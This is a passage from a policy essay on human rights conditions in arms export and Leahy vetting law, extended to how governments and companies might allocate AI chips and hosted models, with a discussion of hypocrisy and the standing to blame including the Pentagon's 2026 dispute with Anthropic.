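In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. According to the court's summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), two of the three grounds failed because the trade secretary had not purported to apply the criteria. The Global Legal Action Network, a group of human rights lawyers, reported in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that this ended the challenge in the British courts. It also pointed out that the judges held it was not for them to decide whether the exemption was compatible with humanitarian law, and never found that it was.

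The government had a serious argument. It saw no realistic prospect of persuading the other partner nations to stop supplying Israel, and the judges thought that view reasonable. Ministers also deserve some credit for admitting the clear risk and openly announcing an exception, which let voters see what they had decided and why, when they could have quietly found that the risk was not clear. But the exception has no obvious limit. CAAT complained that the government had refused to name any level of crime by Israel that would end it. If no amount of harm can end the exception, it resembles an alliance test more than an end-use test, because the government justified it by the effect on allies and not by a lower risk to Palestinians.

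The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for F-35 parts, and its courts reached a different result. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop exporting the parts to Israel within seven days. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should have left the assessment to the minister, but told the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks. In both countries the highest court to hear the case left the judgement of risk to the government. The Dutch minister still had to make that judgement under the criteria, whereas British ministers had already made it and then departed from the criteria.

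### How often the rules stop a sale

A strict rule may change little if officials already think their sales comply with it. The clearest evidence is *Human Rights* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examined Biden's 2023 arms transfer policy and a February 2024 policy that required foreign governments to give credible written assurances that they would obey humanitarian law and let aid through. The State Department paused no transfers because of either policy. The Trump administration rescinded both in early 2025.

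The policies may still have had some effect. Neither lasted much more than two years. State Department officials told the auditors that their existing procedures already met the new standards, but that a change of policy can affect how they weigh particular cases. If an embassy discouraged a request before anyone filed it, that would not show up as a pause. Still, the two policies, despite their stricter wording, produced no visible refusals in a system that approves more than $100 billion of transfers a year.

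Under the assurances policy, the State and Defense Departments reported to Congress in May 2024 on seven countries at war and accepted the assurances of all seven as credible. They also found it "reasonable to assess" that Israel's forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its human rights obligations. They had not reached a conclusion on particular incidents, partly because Israel had not shared complete information, and they did not curtail assistance. As with Saudi Arabia, the government that might have broken the law held much of the evidence.

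American officials also collect little evidence about how buyers use their weapons. Inspectors check that buyers still have the equipment and store it securely, but not whom they have used it on. In the documents GAO reviewed, the State Department had reported to Congress only one substantial violation of the terms of sale, after the Central African Republic passed on American vehicles without permission in 2021. Honduran military police reportedly used American rifles to injure and kill civilians, but officials said they had investigated no allegations of misuse there from 2017 to 2021.

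In August 2023 the State Department began collecting reports of civilian harm from American weapons. It had received 617 by the end of 2024, but had not finished investigating any of those it considered credible. It does not accept reports from outside the US government, although the UN and others had identified thousands of incidents in Gaza alone. The auditors recommended that it consider outside reports, and the department replied that this would be impractical. Britain's Tracker included allegations from UN bodies and campaigners, but officials judged whether the alleged strikes were lawful only after a court told them to.

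The rules sometimes stop sales. After the 2019 judgment, Britain halted new licences for over a year for Saudi arms that might be used in Yemen, although officials issued some by mistake. It also suspended some licences for Israel in 2024. In the first case judges forced officials to answer a question they had avoided, and in the second the foreign secretary made a finding about the buyer's conduct. The American policies changed the standard without requiring more investigation, which may partly explain why they changed so few decisions.

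### From weapons to chips and models

The European and British criteria are the easiest to apply to AI, because they depend on how the goods are likely to be used and treat the state's human rights record as evidence of that. Article 6 of the EU rules already requires member states to apply the EU criteria to goods on the EU's dual-use list, which have both civilian and military uses, if there are serious grounds for believing that the user will be an army, an internal security force or something similar. If the kingdom's interior ministry ordered listed chips to search protest footage, member states would have to apply the human rights criteria. If its health ministry ordered the same chips for hospitals, they would have to apply them only if they had serious grounds for believing that the police would end up using the chips.

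The other rules cover less. The Arms Trade Treaty applies to a closed list of weapons, which does not include chips or models. Section 502B does cover crime control equipment, which might include a system built to identify suspects. Its other licensing provisions concern military items and customers in the security forces, so it does not cover a general-purpose chip for a hospital. Congress could extend section 502B to chips fairly simply, because the test depends on the government's record, not on what the item does. The extended law would also block chips for the hospitals of every government that failed the test, unless the president intervened.

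The words "might be used" are hard to apply to general-purpose items. A guided bomb has few uses, so officials can judge the risk largely from how the buyer's air force has behaved. But almost any powerful chip might help a police force sort through messages. If officials took the criterion literally, they would refuse chips to every government with a repressive past, and the end-use test would become a threshold test. If they required evidence that a particular chip would go to the police, they would refuse hardly anybody. To avoid both results, they would have to judge the buyer's safeguards more than the item.

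AI misuse also leaves less evidence than an air strike. In August 2016 a coalition strike hit a hospital in Abs, in northern Yemen, and killed 19 people. UN investigators studied the crater, and somebody found a wing fragment from a type of guided bomb that Britain supplied. Even with such evidence from many strikes, British officials could not judge half of the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia. A dissident arrested at home may never learn that a model read their messages and picked them out. Journalists and foreign officials could not easily build a Tracker of such cases. The company that hosts a model could build one from its own logs, which strengthens the case for hosted access if a state's record is supposed to guide later decisions.

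Arms export law focuses on the moment of approval. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, an exporter breaks the absolute ban only if it knew of the planned atrocities when it approved the sale. A similar rule for hosted AI would make more sense as a continuing duty, because a company may learn that the secret police are using its model while it is still serving them. Unless their makers build in a way to disable them remotely, chips are more like bombs, which a seller cannot recall.

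The F-35 exemption depended on a shared pool of spares from which Britain could not easily exclude one country. An open-weight model is a more extreme case, since its developer cannot exclude anybody. A data centre that rents chips to many countries may also be similar if the supplier can only cut off the whole site. But a company that hosts a model can close one ministry's account without affecting other customers. A government that wanted to exempt an ally from a rule on hosted models therefore could not truthfully argue that cutting off the ally would disrupt everyone else's access.

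Governments could not review every AI customer case by case. British foreign ministry officials advise on about 16,000 export licence applications a year, while AI companies serve many millions of users. Officials could plausibly review large chip orders and contracts with foreign governments, but not individual accounts. Companies would make most of the remaining decisions, and courts have less power over them than over ministers. CAAT won in 2019 because a minister must exercise legal powers rationally, and judges can require the minister to consider past conduct. A court could not apply that requirement to an AI company that never examined how a police force had used its model.

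## Leahy vetting of military and police units

Arms export criteria apply to a government or to a particular sale. American officials also vet individual military and police units under two statutes known as the Leahy laws, named after Patrick Leahy, the Vermont senator who sponsored the first version in the 1990s. A foreign unit loses US assistance if officials hold credible information linking it to a gross violation of human rights. Section 502B can cut off security assistance to a whole government, whereas the Leahy laws can end one battalion's American training without affecting other battalions. Officials run well over a hundred thousand of these checks a year, so the laws are good evidence of how a test of past conduct works in routine administration.

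### The two laws

The State Department administers one Leahy law, which covers aid under the main American statutes on foreign assistance and arms transfers. The other covers aid that the Defense Department pays for. Officials use section 502B's definition of gross violations, but according to the Congressional Research Service, vetters look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by officials. For vetting, a security force is any body that a state authorises to use force, including by searching, detaining or arresting people.

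"Credible information" is a much lower standard than proof. Officials take it to mean information reliable enough to base a decision on. For the State Department law, Congress has specified that it must support "a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred", and that officials may not reject it solely because the source has criticised American policy. A Leahy vetter considers only whether the unit has already committed a gross violation of human rights, whereas a European official reviewing an export licence must judge whether the buyer might misuse the equipment. One violation is enough, even if it did not involve American weapons.

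| | State Department law | Defense Department law |
|---|---|---|
| When a barred unit can receive aid again | Its government "is taking effective steps" to bring the offenders to justice | Its government has taken "all necessary corrective steps" |
| Emergencies | No exception | Disaster relief, and other humanitarian or national security emergencies |
| Waiver | None | The defence secretary may waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" |
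| Disclosure | The department must name barred units publicly, unless it justifies secrecy to Congress | The department must tell Congress within 15 days if it uses a waiver or exception |

For a barred unit to regain eligibility for US assistance, State Department guidance requires a credible investigation, followed by impartial prosecution or suitable discipline. Transferring the offenders to another unit or merely opening an investigation is not enough. The Defense Department has been more lenient, suggesting that removing the offender and training the rest of the unit in the law of war might be enough. GAO's *Additional Guidance, Monitoring, and Training Could Improve Implementation of the Leahy Laws* (2013) reports that State Department officials knew of no case in which the secretary had used the exception for governments taking steps to bring offenders to justice. The Defense Department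 had never used its own exception for corrective steps, or its waiver.

Vetting also requires officials to know which unit will get the aid. They usually know this for a training course, but a shipment of shells may go to a defence ministry, which then distributes it. Congress amended the State Department law in 2022 to deal with such cases. The law now requires the secretary of state to give the recipient government a list of its barred units, and the government must agree in writing to keep the aid from them.

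### From the embassy to a decision

Suppose the American embassy in the hypothetical kingdom wants to send thirty officers from a riot squad on a course. An embassy official enters the names of the officers and the squad in the State Department's vetting database. Colleagues then check visa records, political files and the local press, and may ask human rights groups what they know. They vet the squad as well as the officers, so a blameless officer from an abusive squad cannot attend.

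The kingdom jails its critics, so the file goes from the embassy to Washington. The State Department's human rights bureau and the bureau for the region then search again, also using information from other agencies. The check would end at the embassy if the department considered the kingdom a functioning democracy without significant human rights problems. Since 2022, people outside the US government have been able to report abuses through an online gateway.

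The vetters find an article in an independent newspaper alleging that members of the squad beat a prisoner to death two years ago. Department guidance treats most independent newspapers and the major international human rights organisations as relatively credible, and advises more caution about opposition groups and small organisations. If the vetters judge the article credible and the kingdom has prosecuted nobody, they bar the squad from the course. The State Department must then tell the kingdom's government why and, as far as practicable, help it bring those responsible to justice.

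Vetting depends on somebody having published an account of the abuse. In a country that jails journalists, perhaps nobody would dare, and vetters who found nothing would clear the unit. Vetters also use the State Department's annual human rights reports, which became much shorter in 2025. Supervision has also been incomplete. By July 2013 the human rights bureau had reviewed the vetting procedures of only 43 of the 159 embassies that had done any vetting in the previous fiscal year. State Department policy at the time also let officials clear equipment shipments by memo, without checking each unit in the database.

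### How many units the laws stop

In 2011 the State Department vetted about 200,000 units and individuals and barred 1,766 of them, or just under 0.9 per cent, for gross violations. Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, cites the department for a figure of less than one per cent. Officials vetted more than 160,000 in fiscal year 2012, and a database they began using in 2010 made vetting on this scale possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance*.

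Detailed figures for later years are hard to find. Charles Blaha, who ran the State Department office that does the vetting, wrote in *Except for Israel* (2025) that it handled over 200,000 requests a year and barred thousands of units, including some in Turkey, a NATO ally. He cited these figures to contrast them with Israel's. They suggest a refusal rate of a few per cent at most. The department generally does not publicise its decisions, and Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, noted that the Defense Department did not have to publish any vetting results.

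A low refusal rate could mean that most units have clean records, or that vetters miss many abuses. It could also mean that embassies don't nominate units they expect to fail, in which case the laws have an effect before anyone files a request. The budget doesn't allow much investigation. Congress provided $20 million for vetting in fiscal year 2024, or about $100 a request if the number of requests was still around 200,000.

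Some American officers have thought the laws too strict. Admiral William McRaven, then head of US Special Operations Command, complained that the laws prevented his forces from training units that America needed, such as those fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker asked whether the problem was the law, the way officials applied it, or the Nigerians not wanting the training. The refusal rate for one army with a terrible record could be many times higher than the low overall rate, so the overall rate does not settle the matter.

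### Four countries with their own forums

The State Department has set up panels called Leahy vetting forums for some countries that receive aid in bulk. Each panel reviews reports of gross human rights violations and the recipient government's response. Then either the department gives that government a list of barred units or the panel makes a recommendation to the secretary of state. Since 2021 the department has developed forums for Israel, Ukraine, Egypt and Jordan. According to GAO's *State Can Improve Response to Allegations of Civilians Harmed* (2025), the department has identified barred units in Ukraine, Egypt and Jordan. GAO lists none for Israel, which receives more American security assistance than any of the other three.

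In ordinary vetting a single objection can halt aid, but the Israeli panel's members, who include the embassy in Jerusalem and the State Department's Near East bureau, must agree, and officials consult the Israeli government before they recommend withholding anything (Israel National News). During a delay, an Israeli battalion can go on using American equipment until officials reach a finding against it, whereas the kingdom's riot squad gets no course until officials clear it.

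In September 2025 the State Department's inspector general finished a classified review of vetting for bulk aid. The Washington Post reported on an unclassified part of it, which eleven senators quoted in a letter to the secretary of state (Senator Van Hollen's office, 2025). The inspector general had found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza, which the department would need "multiple years" to review. The department's forum for vetting Israeli units also involved more senior officials and took longer than reviews for other countries. The senators asked for the same process for every country. A year later the legal publication Lawfare obtained the inspector general's report, and *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (McBrien, 2026) put the backlog at more than 12 years.

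Blaha (2026), in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"*, treats the findings as proof that the department broke the law. Blaha has inside knowledge of the vetting process, but also helps to lead the effort behind a lawsuit that Palestinians and Palestinian Americans filed against the department in December 2024. Organisers of the suit wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that Tim Rieser, the Leahy aide who led the drafting of the vetting law, also denounces an "Israel exception".

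Officials have said little in public to defend the process. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, denied in April 2024 that the department had a double standard. A week later the department announced that it had found gross violations by five Israeli units before the war in Gaza, and that Israel had dealt adequately with four of the units. In August it cleared the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, whose soldiers had detained Omar Assad, an elderly Palestinian American who died of a heart attack. Just Security's *The State Department’s Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit from Leahy Law* objected that nobody in the battalion had faced charges over the death. The Israeli army had reprimanded the battalion's commander and removed two officers from their posts. That might count as discipline under the department's guidance, but it seems light for a death in custody.

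The huge number of allegations from the war might also explain why reviews are slow, and Israel's independent courts might explain why officials more readily believe that it would punish offenders. Neither explains why Israel is consulted before a recommendation when other countries are not, or why one objection is enough to hold up aid for a Kenyan police squad but not for an Israeli battalion.

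### The laws in 2026

Both laws are still in force, but in December 2025 the State Department told GAO that it had stopped using a related 2023 procedure for investigating civilian harm from American weapons. Officials said that no statute required the procedure and that it would not get enough staff. In January 2026 they added that they still tracked incidents when reviewing arms transfers. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Congressional Proposal Could Deepen US Complicity* (2026) that a provision in the annual defence bill would expand military cooperation with Israel while shielding it from further congressional oversight.

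The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had agreed to send about $35 million in military aid, including armoured personnel carriers, to Cameroon's Rapid Intervention Battalion (relayed in Raw Story, *‘Grotesque’ Trump deal arms foreign unit accused of torturing people to death*, 2026, and 程欣瑩, *金援戰爭罪戰犯?*, 2026). In return, Cameroon must accept people deported from the United States, and it has taken at least 36. The Taiwanese journalist 程欣瑩 noted that Washington had earlier halted aid to the battalion over alleged abuses.

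Neither Leahy law has an exception for cooperation on migration. If the laws cover this aid, it is lawful only if officials no longer have credible information against the receiving unit or Cameroon has dealt with the offenders. If the Pentagon is paying, it could instead invoke an emergency exception or its waiver. Officials might also define the unit narrowly and vet only the company that gets the vehicles.

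### Whether vetting changes conduct

The State Department says the Leahy laws are meant to encourage foreign governments to prevent abuses and punish those responsible. Supporters also want to keep the United States from being associated with abusive forces, which the laws can achieve even if nobody reforms. It is much harder to show that the laws have changed how soldiers behave.

After members of Kopassus, Indonesia's special forces, kidnapped activists in the late 1990s, the United States cut off assistance to the force for 12 years. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, restored limited contact in 2010, citing reforms. Three years later Kopassus soldiers broke into a prison and shot four detainees dead. A military court convicted the killers, which would have been unlikely under the dictatorship that ruled Indonesia until 1998. But Indonesia became a democracy during the ban, so the loss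 of American training may have had little to do with the change.

The evidence from Colombia is also mixed. In 2003 the United States suspended aid to an air force unit whose helicopter crew had bombed the village of Santo Domingo in 1998, killing 17 civilians, and Colombian courts later convicted members of the crew. Over the same decade, Colombian soldiers were murdering civilians and presenting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombia's war crimes tribunal has counted at least 6,402 such victims between 2002 and 2008, when the United States was vetting Colombian units for one of its largest aid programmes. The killings fell sharply after Colombian journalists exposed them in 2008 and the government dismissed more than twenty soldiers, including generals. Vetting probably helped in the Santo Domingo case, where the United States could identify the unit and the crime, but it did not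 stop a practice that had spread through much of the army.

Governments can also evade a ban by reorganising their units. Human Rights First reported that a Salvadoran police unit continued to receive American help after documented killings in 2017. The Salvadoran government disbanded the unit the next year and moved several of its officers to a new one, which later also received American help.

Blaha has argued that enforcing the law against Israel would have prevented much of the harm to civilians in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). This claim is hard to test. Barring a few battalions from aid would have left the rest with American equipment, and Israel makes many weapons itself. The threat of losing aid might have led commanders to punish more offenders, but the cases from Indonesia and Colombia are too few and too affected by other events to show how likely that was.

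### Sales that the laws do not cover

As they stand, the Leahy laws would cover little of the AI trade. The executive branch interprets "assistance" as help paid for with money that Congress appropriates, so it does no Leahy vetting when a foreign government buys weapons with its own money. The United States authorised $157.5 billion of direct commercial sales of defence articles in fiscal year 2023, and the Leahy laws applied to none of them. AI companies mostly sell chips and models commercially too. The State Department would have to vet a police force if it paid for the force's subscription to a model as part of an aid programme, but not if the force used its own money.

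A sale of armoured vehicles to the Turkish police in 1998 shows how easily a buyer can switch from government to private funding. The US government's export bank refused to finance 39 of the 140 vehicles because they were going to provinces where the police had been implicated in abuses. The manufacturer, General Dynamics, financed the 39 itself. An AI company could likewise replace a government grant with free credits.

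Congress could extend vetting to commercial AI contracts with foreign security forces. The kingdom's hospitals would not need vetting, since a health ministry has no power to search or arrest people. Its police would need vetting, but many units that misuse AI would pass because their abuses are not on the list of gross violations. A squad that had used AI to identify hundreds of peaceful protesters, but had never killed or tortured anyone, would probably pass. An intelligence service that read everybody's messages but left the arrests to others might not count as a security force.

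### One ministry, one account

Suppose the kingdom's interior ministry rents a hosted model for all its staff, who work in the passport office, the traffic police, the prisons and a political squad that tortures detainees. If the vetters treat the ministry as the unit, the squad's crimes also bar the passport clerks from using the model. This is close to applying a threshold test to the whole ministry. The outcome also depends on how the kingdom arranges its offices, since the clerks would keep the model if the foreign ministry handled passports.

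If the vetters treat the squad as the unit, somebody has to keep the squad from using the model. Under the approach Congress adopted in 2022 for bulk aid, the ministry that employs the torturers would sign a promise to do so. An AI company can do better because it controls the logins. It could give each office its own account and refuse one to the squad.

But a squad officer could ask a passport clerk to run a search and send over the answer. An inspector may notice that a vetted unit's rifles are missing if it lends them to another unit, but sharing an answer leaves nothing missing. The company would therefore have to limit what each account can do as well as who holds it. For example, the passport account could compare an applicant with the photograph on file but not pick faces out of a crowd. The company would then be applying an end-use test, and would use the unit's record mainly to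 decide how tight the limits should be.

### What account logs could show

Neither Leahy law requires American officials to monitor equipment after delivery. In December 2025, Defense News reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that officials improperly tracked over $13 billion of military aid to Israel (Noury, 2025).

A company that hosts a model can record which account sent a request, when, with what files, and what the model returned. Its staff could see that the passport office had uploaded four thousand faces from street cameras on the night after a march. They might also detect a barred squad using a clerk's account from the kind of searches it ran. British officials had no comparable records when they tried to judge Saudi air strikes.

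However, the logs identify an account, not the person using it, so they would not show which squad made a request if officers shared passwords. A request to find a man looks much the same whether he has kidnapped a child or leads the opposition. Many governments would also insist on a contract that stops the company from keeping or reading their requests, partly because police files are legitimately confidential. The company gets no logs if the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

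Logs of AI use can't show a beating in a cell, so they could supplement but not replace the reports from newspapers and human rights groups that vetters use now. If an account searched for a trade unionist and a human rights group reported his disappearance two days later, neither fact alone would identify the unit responsible, but together they would probably amount to credible information. This would require the company to keep the logs and somebody outside the ministry to be allowed to compare them with the report.

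## Hypocrisy and the allocator's own record

The State Department's Leahy law bars American aid to foreign security units whose torturers go unpunished. The CIA tortured prisoners in secret prisons abroad after 2001, and in 2012 the US Justice Department closed its last investigations of the programme without charging anyone. If the CIA belonged to another country, American officials would probably have to refuse it aid. People who oppose an American human rights test for AI often cite such examples, and some conclude that the United States has no right to judge other countries.

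### Three complaints in one charge

A critic who calls an allocator hypocritical may mean that it breaks the standard it enforces, that it does not believe in the standard, or that it has no right to judge others by it. People usually make these complaints together, but one can be true without the others. A government whose police beat prisoners may sincerely think torture is wrong but fail to control its police. Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* discusses how French governments in the 1990s demanded democratic reforms in return for aid while selling weapons to dictators. France was a democracy, so it met its own standard, but the arms sales made it doubtful that its governments cared much about democracy there. An allocator with a clean record may still have no right to condemn a foreign riot squad if it trained the squad.

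According to Carey, some philosophers think hypocrisy is wrong because hypocrites deceive themselves or other people, and others think it is wrong because hypocrites hold other people to a different standard from their own. Recent work has focused on standing, the entitlement to blame.

### Losing the right to blame

Much of that work responds to G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006). Cohen began with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify Palestinian attacks on civilians. Without defending the attacks, Cohen argued that the ambassador was in no position to condemn them, because Israel had itself killed innocent people and shared responsibility for the grievances behind the attacks. A reply with the same title, *Casting the first stone*, argued that Cohen's own condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he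 had no standing either, which illustrates that anyone who raises the standing objection can face it too.

R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that people can lose the right to blame others for a fault they share, because everyone has an interest in being spared moral criticism. In his view, when we blame people, we assume they have given up their protection from criticism by doing wrong, so we owe it to them to give up our own if we have done the same. Hypocrites keep that protection for themselves, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own.

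Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, also appeal to equality but focus on a person's disposition to blame. They imagine two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance test. Jeff reproaches Kate, who asks who he is to blame her. Her reply has much less force if Jeff also blames himself. On their account, a hypocrite has committed the fault and is disposed to blame others for it but not himself, with no good reason for the difference. The right to blame others rests on everyone being equally subject to moral rules. Hypocrites reject that equality by exempting themselves, so they forfeit the right, much as a son who has disowned his family cannot come back and claim his inheritance.

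If Fritz and Miller are right, a bad record does not by itself deprive a state of standing. Their example is Nina, who often lies out of weakness, feels awful every time, and may still blame other liars. The age and seriousness of a fault matter only as evidence of whether the person would now blame himself for it. So a government that prosecutes its own torturers can still condemn torture elsewhere. The decision to charge nobody over the CIA programme probably harmed American standing more than the torture alone would have. Fritz and Miller accept that someone who blames everyone except a favourite also loses standing, which would count against an allocator that excuses its friends.

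Macalester Bell thinks that people do not lose the right to blame others by being hypocritical. People also blame others in mean, petty and arrogant ways, and we still think they have the right to do it. We can also learn from a corrupt critic. Bell worries, too, that if past wrongdoing disqualified critics, hardly anyone could blame anybody. Fritz and Miller reply that blame can be useful even when the critic has no right to it, and that an arrogant critic may still hold himself to his own rule. Their test does not require a clean past, so it avoids Bell's last worry. The test is hard to apply to a government, though, because a court may condemn what the foreign ministry excuses, and it is unclear which of them shows the state's disposition.

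Philosophers also disagree about whether a critic with a bad record may condemn someone whose record is worse. *Let's See You Do Better* (Todd, 2023) defends the rule that you may criticise someone by a standard only if you do better by it yourself. This rule would let the United States condemn Cuba as long as its own record is better. Fabre, in a passage quoted in *Waving the Banner of Democracy* (Nili, 2024), argues that a better record may not be enough. She thinks that the American penal system's treatment of African Americans is less wrong than what Castro's officials did to Cubans, but wrong enough that American administrations lack the standing to condemn Cuba.

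### What a hypocrite can still get right

Critics who lose the standing to blame others can still make true accusations, just as a smoker is correct to say that smoking causes cancer. Todd takes an example from a 1940 film about Thomas Edison, in which Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong and won't work. The workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one, and Edison answers that "a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one". Todd agrees with Edison, because the rule about doing better applies to criticising the workman, not to judging the spring.

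The Chinese government publishes a regular report on human rights violations in the United States. Its own record gives it little right to condemn anyone, but what it writes about American prisons may still be true, so a reader has to check it against other evidence.

Yaure (2024), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that challenges to a critic's standing are useful because they start a conversation that can bring the two sides' moral understanding closer. A government that answers an accusation of torture with "look at your own prisons" is avoiding the accusation, but the accuser may still learn something by examining its own prisons.

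Hypocrisy does more harm when the accuser asks for trust. If a smoker warns that smoking is harmful, anyone can check the evidence. But if an allocator refuses chips to a country because of classified intelligence, outsiders have only its word, and its insincerity in earlier cases is a good reason to doubt it.

### Precaution or punishment

An allocator can refuse access to AI without blaming anyone. A barman who drove home drunk last year may still refuse another drink to a customer holding car keys. If the customer points out what the barman did, that gives the barman no reason to serve him. Nili similarly asks why a government's failure to stop its own police from using illegal force should weaken its reasons for not arming a brutal dictatorship. The failure hardly weakens those reasons when the aim is to keep a dangerous item from someone who would misuse it.

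Suppose the barman instead bans the man for a year, to teach him a lesson about drink-driving. Then it matters whether the barman drives home drunk himself. Nili explains that, on the view that hypocrisy offends against equality, punishing people for a wrong one also commits is worse than merely condemning them for it, because punishment escalates blame.

Officials can call any refusal a precaution, but what they do when the risk changes can show whether it is one. The hypothetical kingdom that jails its critics and wants AI chips for its hospitals is again a useful example. If the allocator is refusing as a precaution, it should relent once inspectors can see how the hospitals use the chips. If it keeps refusing because it thinks the kingdom deserves it, the refusal is a punishment, and the kingdom can fairly ask what gives the allocator the right to impose one.

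Nili also shows how hypocrisy can count against a precaution. Some actions are right whatever the motive. A selfish man who finds his neighbour's teenage son alone and in danger should take him home, even if he does it only to impress a woman. But he should not volunteer to look after the boy for two years, because he would do it badly. Nili compares cancelling the visas of a corrupt elite to taking the boy home, and wide-ranging economic sanctions to looking after him for two years. A government that does not care about the people living under a regime is unlikely to notice which goods they depend on, or to adjust the sanctions as their lives get worse.

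Even a thoroughly cynical allocator can properly refuse a single order of face-matching software from a foreign interior ministry. Licensing all of a country's AI chips takes continuing work. Officials have to keep deciding which hospitals to supply, checking how those hospitals use the chips and finding out how patients fare at hospitals that don't get them. An allocator that has shown little concern for foreigners is likely to do this carelessly, so its hypocrisy is a practical reason to prefer narrow refusals.

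Admitting one's faults doesn't settle the matter either. In February 2021 Antony Blinken, the new US secretary of state, told National Public Radio that America showed strength by confronting its deficits openly. On Fritz and Miller's account, sincere self-blame of this kind could restore a government's standing to blame others. Nili thinks the suspicion about its motives would remain, because admitting faults doesn't show why a government is imposing the sanctions. Foreign governments also have to consider whether the next administration will keep the policy.

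### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026), the Pentagon then took the unprecedented step of designating the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. On 24 March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues and is not a final judgment. The court found that the Pentagon had acted to punish Anthropic for refusing, not to protect national security, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning retaliation for protected speech.

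The Pentagon had presented the designation as a precaution, but the court found it was a punishment. Other evidence supports the court. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. By late April the White House was preparing an executive action to let federal agencies bypass the designation and use the model too. Officials who thought the supplier dangerous would not have wanted more of its product, although different parts of the government may have disagreed with one another.

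A defence ministry can object to a supplier's veto without planning any mass surveillance, since in a democracy the government usually decides which lawful uses to make of military equipment. But the United States sets conditions on how foreign buyers may use American chips. If the court was right, the United States also punished an American company for setting conditions on how the Pentagon could use its models, and so broke the standard it applies as an allocator.

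Anthropic ruled out two uses regardless of the customer's record, so the same refusal would apply to the kingdom's army or Denmark's. Because it did not have to accuse the Pentagon of any past abuse, it did not need the standing to blame anyone. Its reasons would have been just as good if the company had faults of its own.

### An allocator that is also a candidate

When the United States only sells chips, it is not competing with the buyer, so its own human rights record mostly doesn't bear on the decision. But in a comparison of which states should build or hold the most powerful AI, the United States is both the judge and one of the applicants. It can be right about another state's abuses despite its own, but if it claims to have the best record, someone has to examine that record.

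Nili argues that judging others need not involve claiming to be superior. A judge sits above a defendant to show that the defendant is not above the law. That defence works because judges are also subject to the law, so it would not cover an American allocator that compared other states' records but left out its own, as the State Department's annual reports do.

Suppose the standard covers torture, detention without trial, domestic surveillance and the use of force abroad since 2001.

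| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | The CIA tortured at least 39 prisoners, by a Senate committee's count | The UN human rights office found allegations of torture in Xinjiang credible in 2022 |
| Detention without trial | About 780 men held at Guantánamo Bay, most without charge | Perhaps a million or more people held in Xinjiang, by researchers' estimates |
| Surveillance at home | Secret bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015 | Police systems in Xinjiang that give people risk scores |
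| Force abroad | Invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, strikes on boats, and the seizure of Venezuela's president | No full-scale war, but agents have seized critics in other countries |

Both governments have done things on the list, so a strict threshold would exclude them both. China treats people at home far worse, chiefly because of the scale of its abuses in Xinjiang, while the United States has killed many more people abroad. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other, so the choice depends on what the AI is for. If it will read messages and pick faces out of crowds, the domestic record matters most and the United States is clearly the safer holder. If it will choose targets in foreign wars, the American record offers little reassurance, though China may have killed fewer people abroad only because it lacked the means.

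The same standard applies to China when it is the allocator, as it is when its companies export facial recognition. If China claimed to distribute AI more fairly than Washington does, that claim would have to hold up against the first three rows of the table.

### Whether a bad record can be corrected

Defenders of the American claim can concede everything in the table and answer that American abuses are correctable. Courts can stop the government, journalists can expose it and voters can remove it, whereas the Chinese Communist Party controls the courts and the press and faces no competitive national election. This is a better answer than denying the abuses, partly because officials who are likely to be exposed and removed have less reason to misuse AI, and any misuse should end sooner. Correction also resembles the self-blame that Fritz and Miller ask for. In later work they discuss a puzzle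 about this requirement. If hypocrites can regain standing only by blaming themselves, they seem to need the right to blame that they have lost. A state has less trouble with this, because a court that took no part in an abuse can condemn the officials who did.

The history of American surveillance gives the reply some support. From 2001 the NSA secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2013, an appeals court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month. But it had run for more than a decade, and the newspapers knew about it only because Edward Snowden, a contractor whom the government then charged with espionage, gave them the files.

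Correction was quicker in the Anthropic case, where the court intervened within months. Anthropic is a rich company with good lawyers, it knew exactly what the government had done to it, and it was in the United States.

Foreigners have had much less success. In 2004 the CIA flew Khaled el-Masri, a German whom it had mistaken for a terrorist, from Macedonia to Afghanistan and held him there for months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because they accepted that a trial would expose state secrets. As a foreigner, he also couldn't vote in American elections. The reply is therefore weakest for military AI and foreign surveillance, where most of the victims would be foreigners too.

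The American institutions that correct abuses are also getting weaker, judging by recent falls in the country's Freedom House and V-Dem scores. Abuses are still far more likely to be corrected in the United States than in China, but an allocator that relies on this difference has to keep measuring it, and should give other states credit for the same kind of institutions. If the kingdom had independent judges who regularly freed its critics, that should count in its favor.

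AI may make secret abuses harder to correct. The phone records programme came to light because one of the many people who worked on it exposed it. If an agency gave the analysts' work to a model, fewer people would know enough to leak anything, and a court would need the model's logs to find out what the model had done.

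## Selectivity and the unequal treatment of similar records

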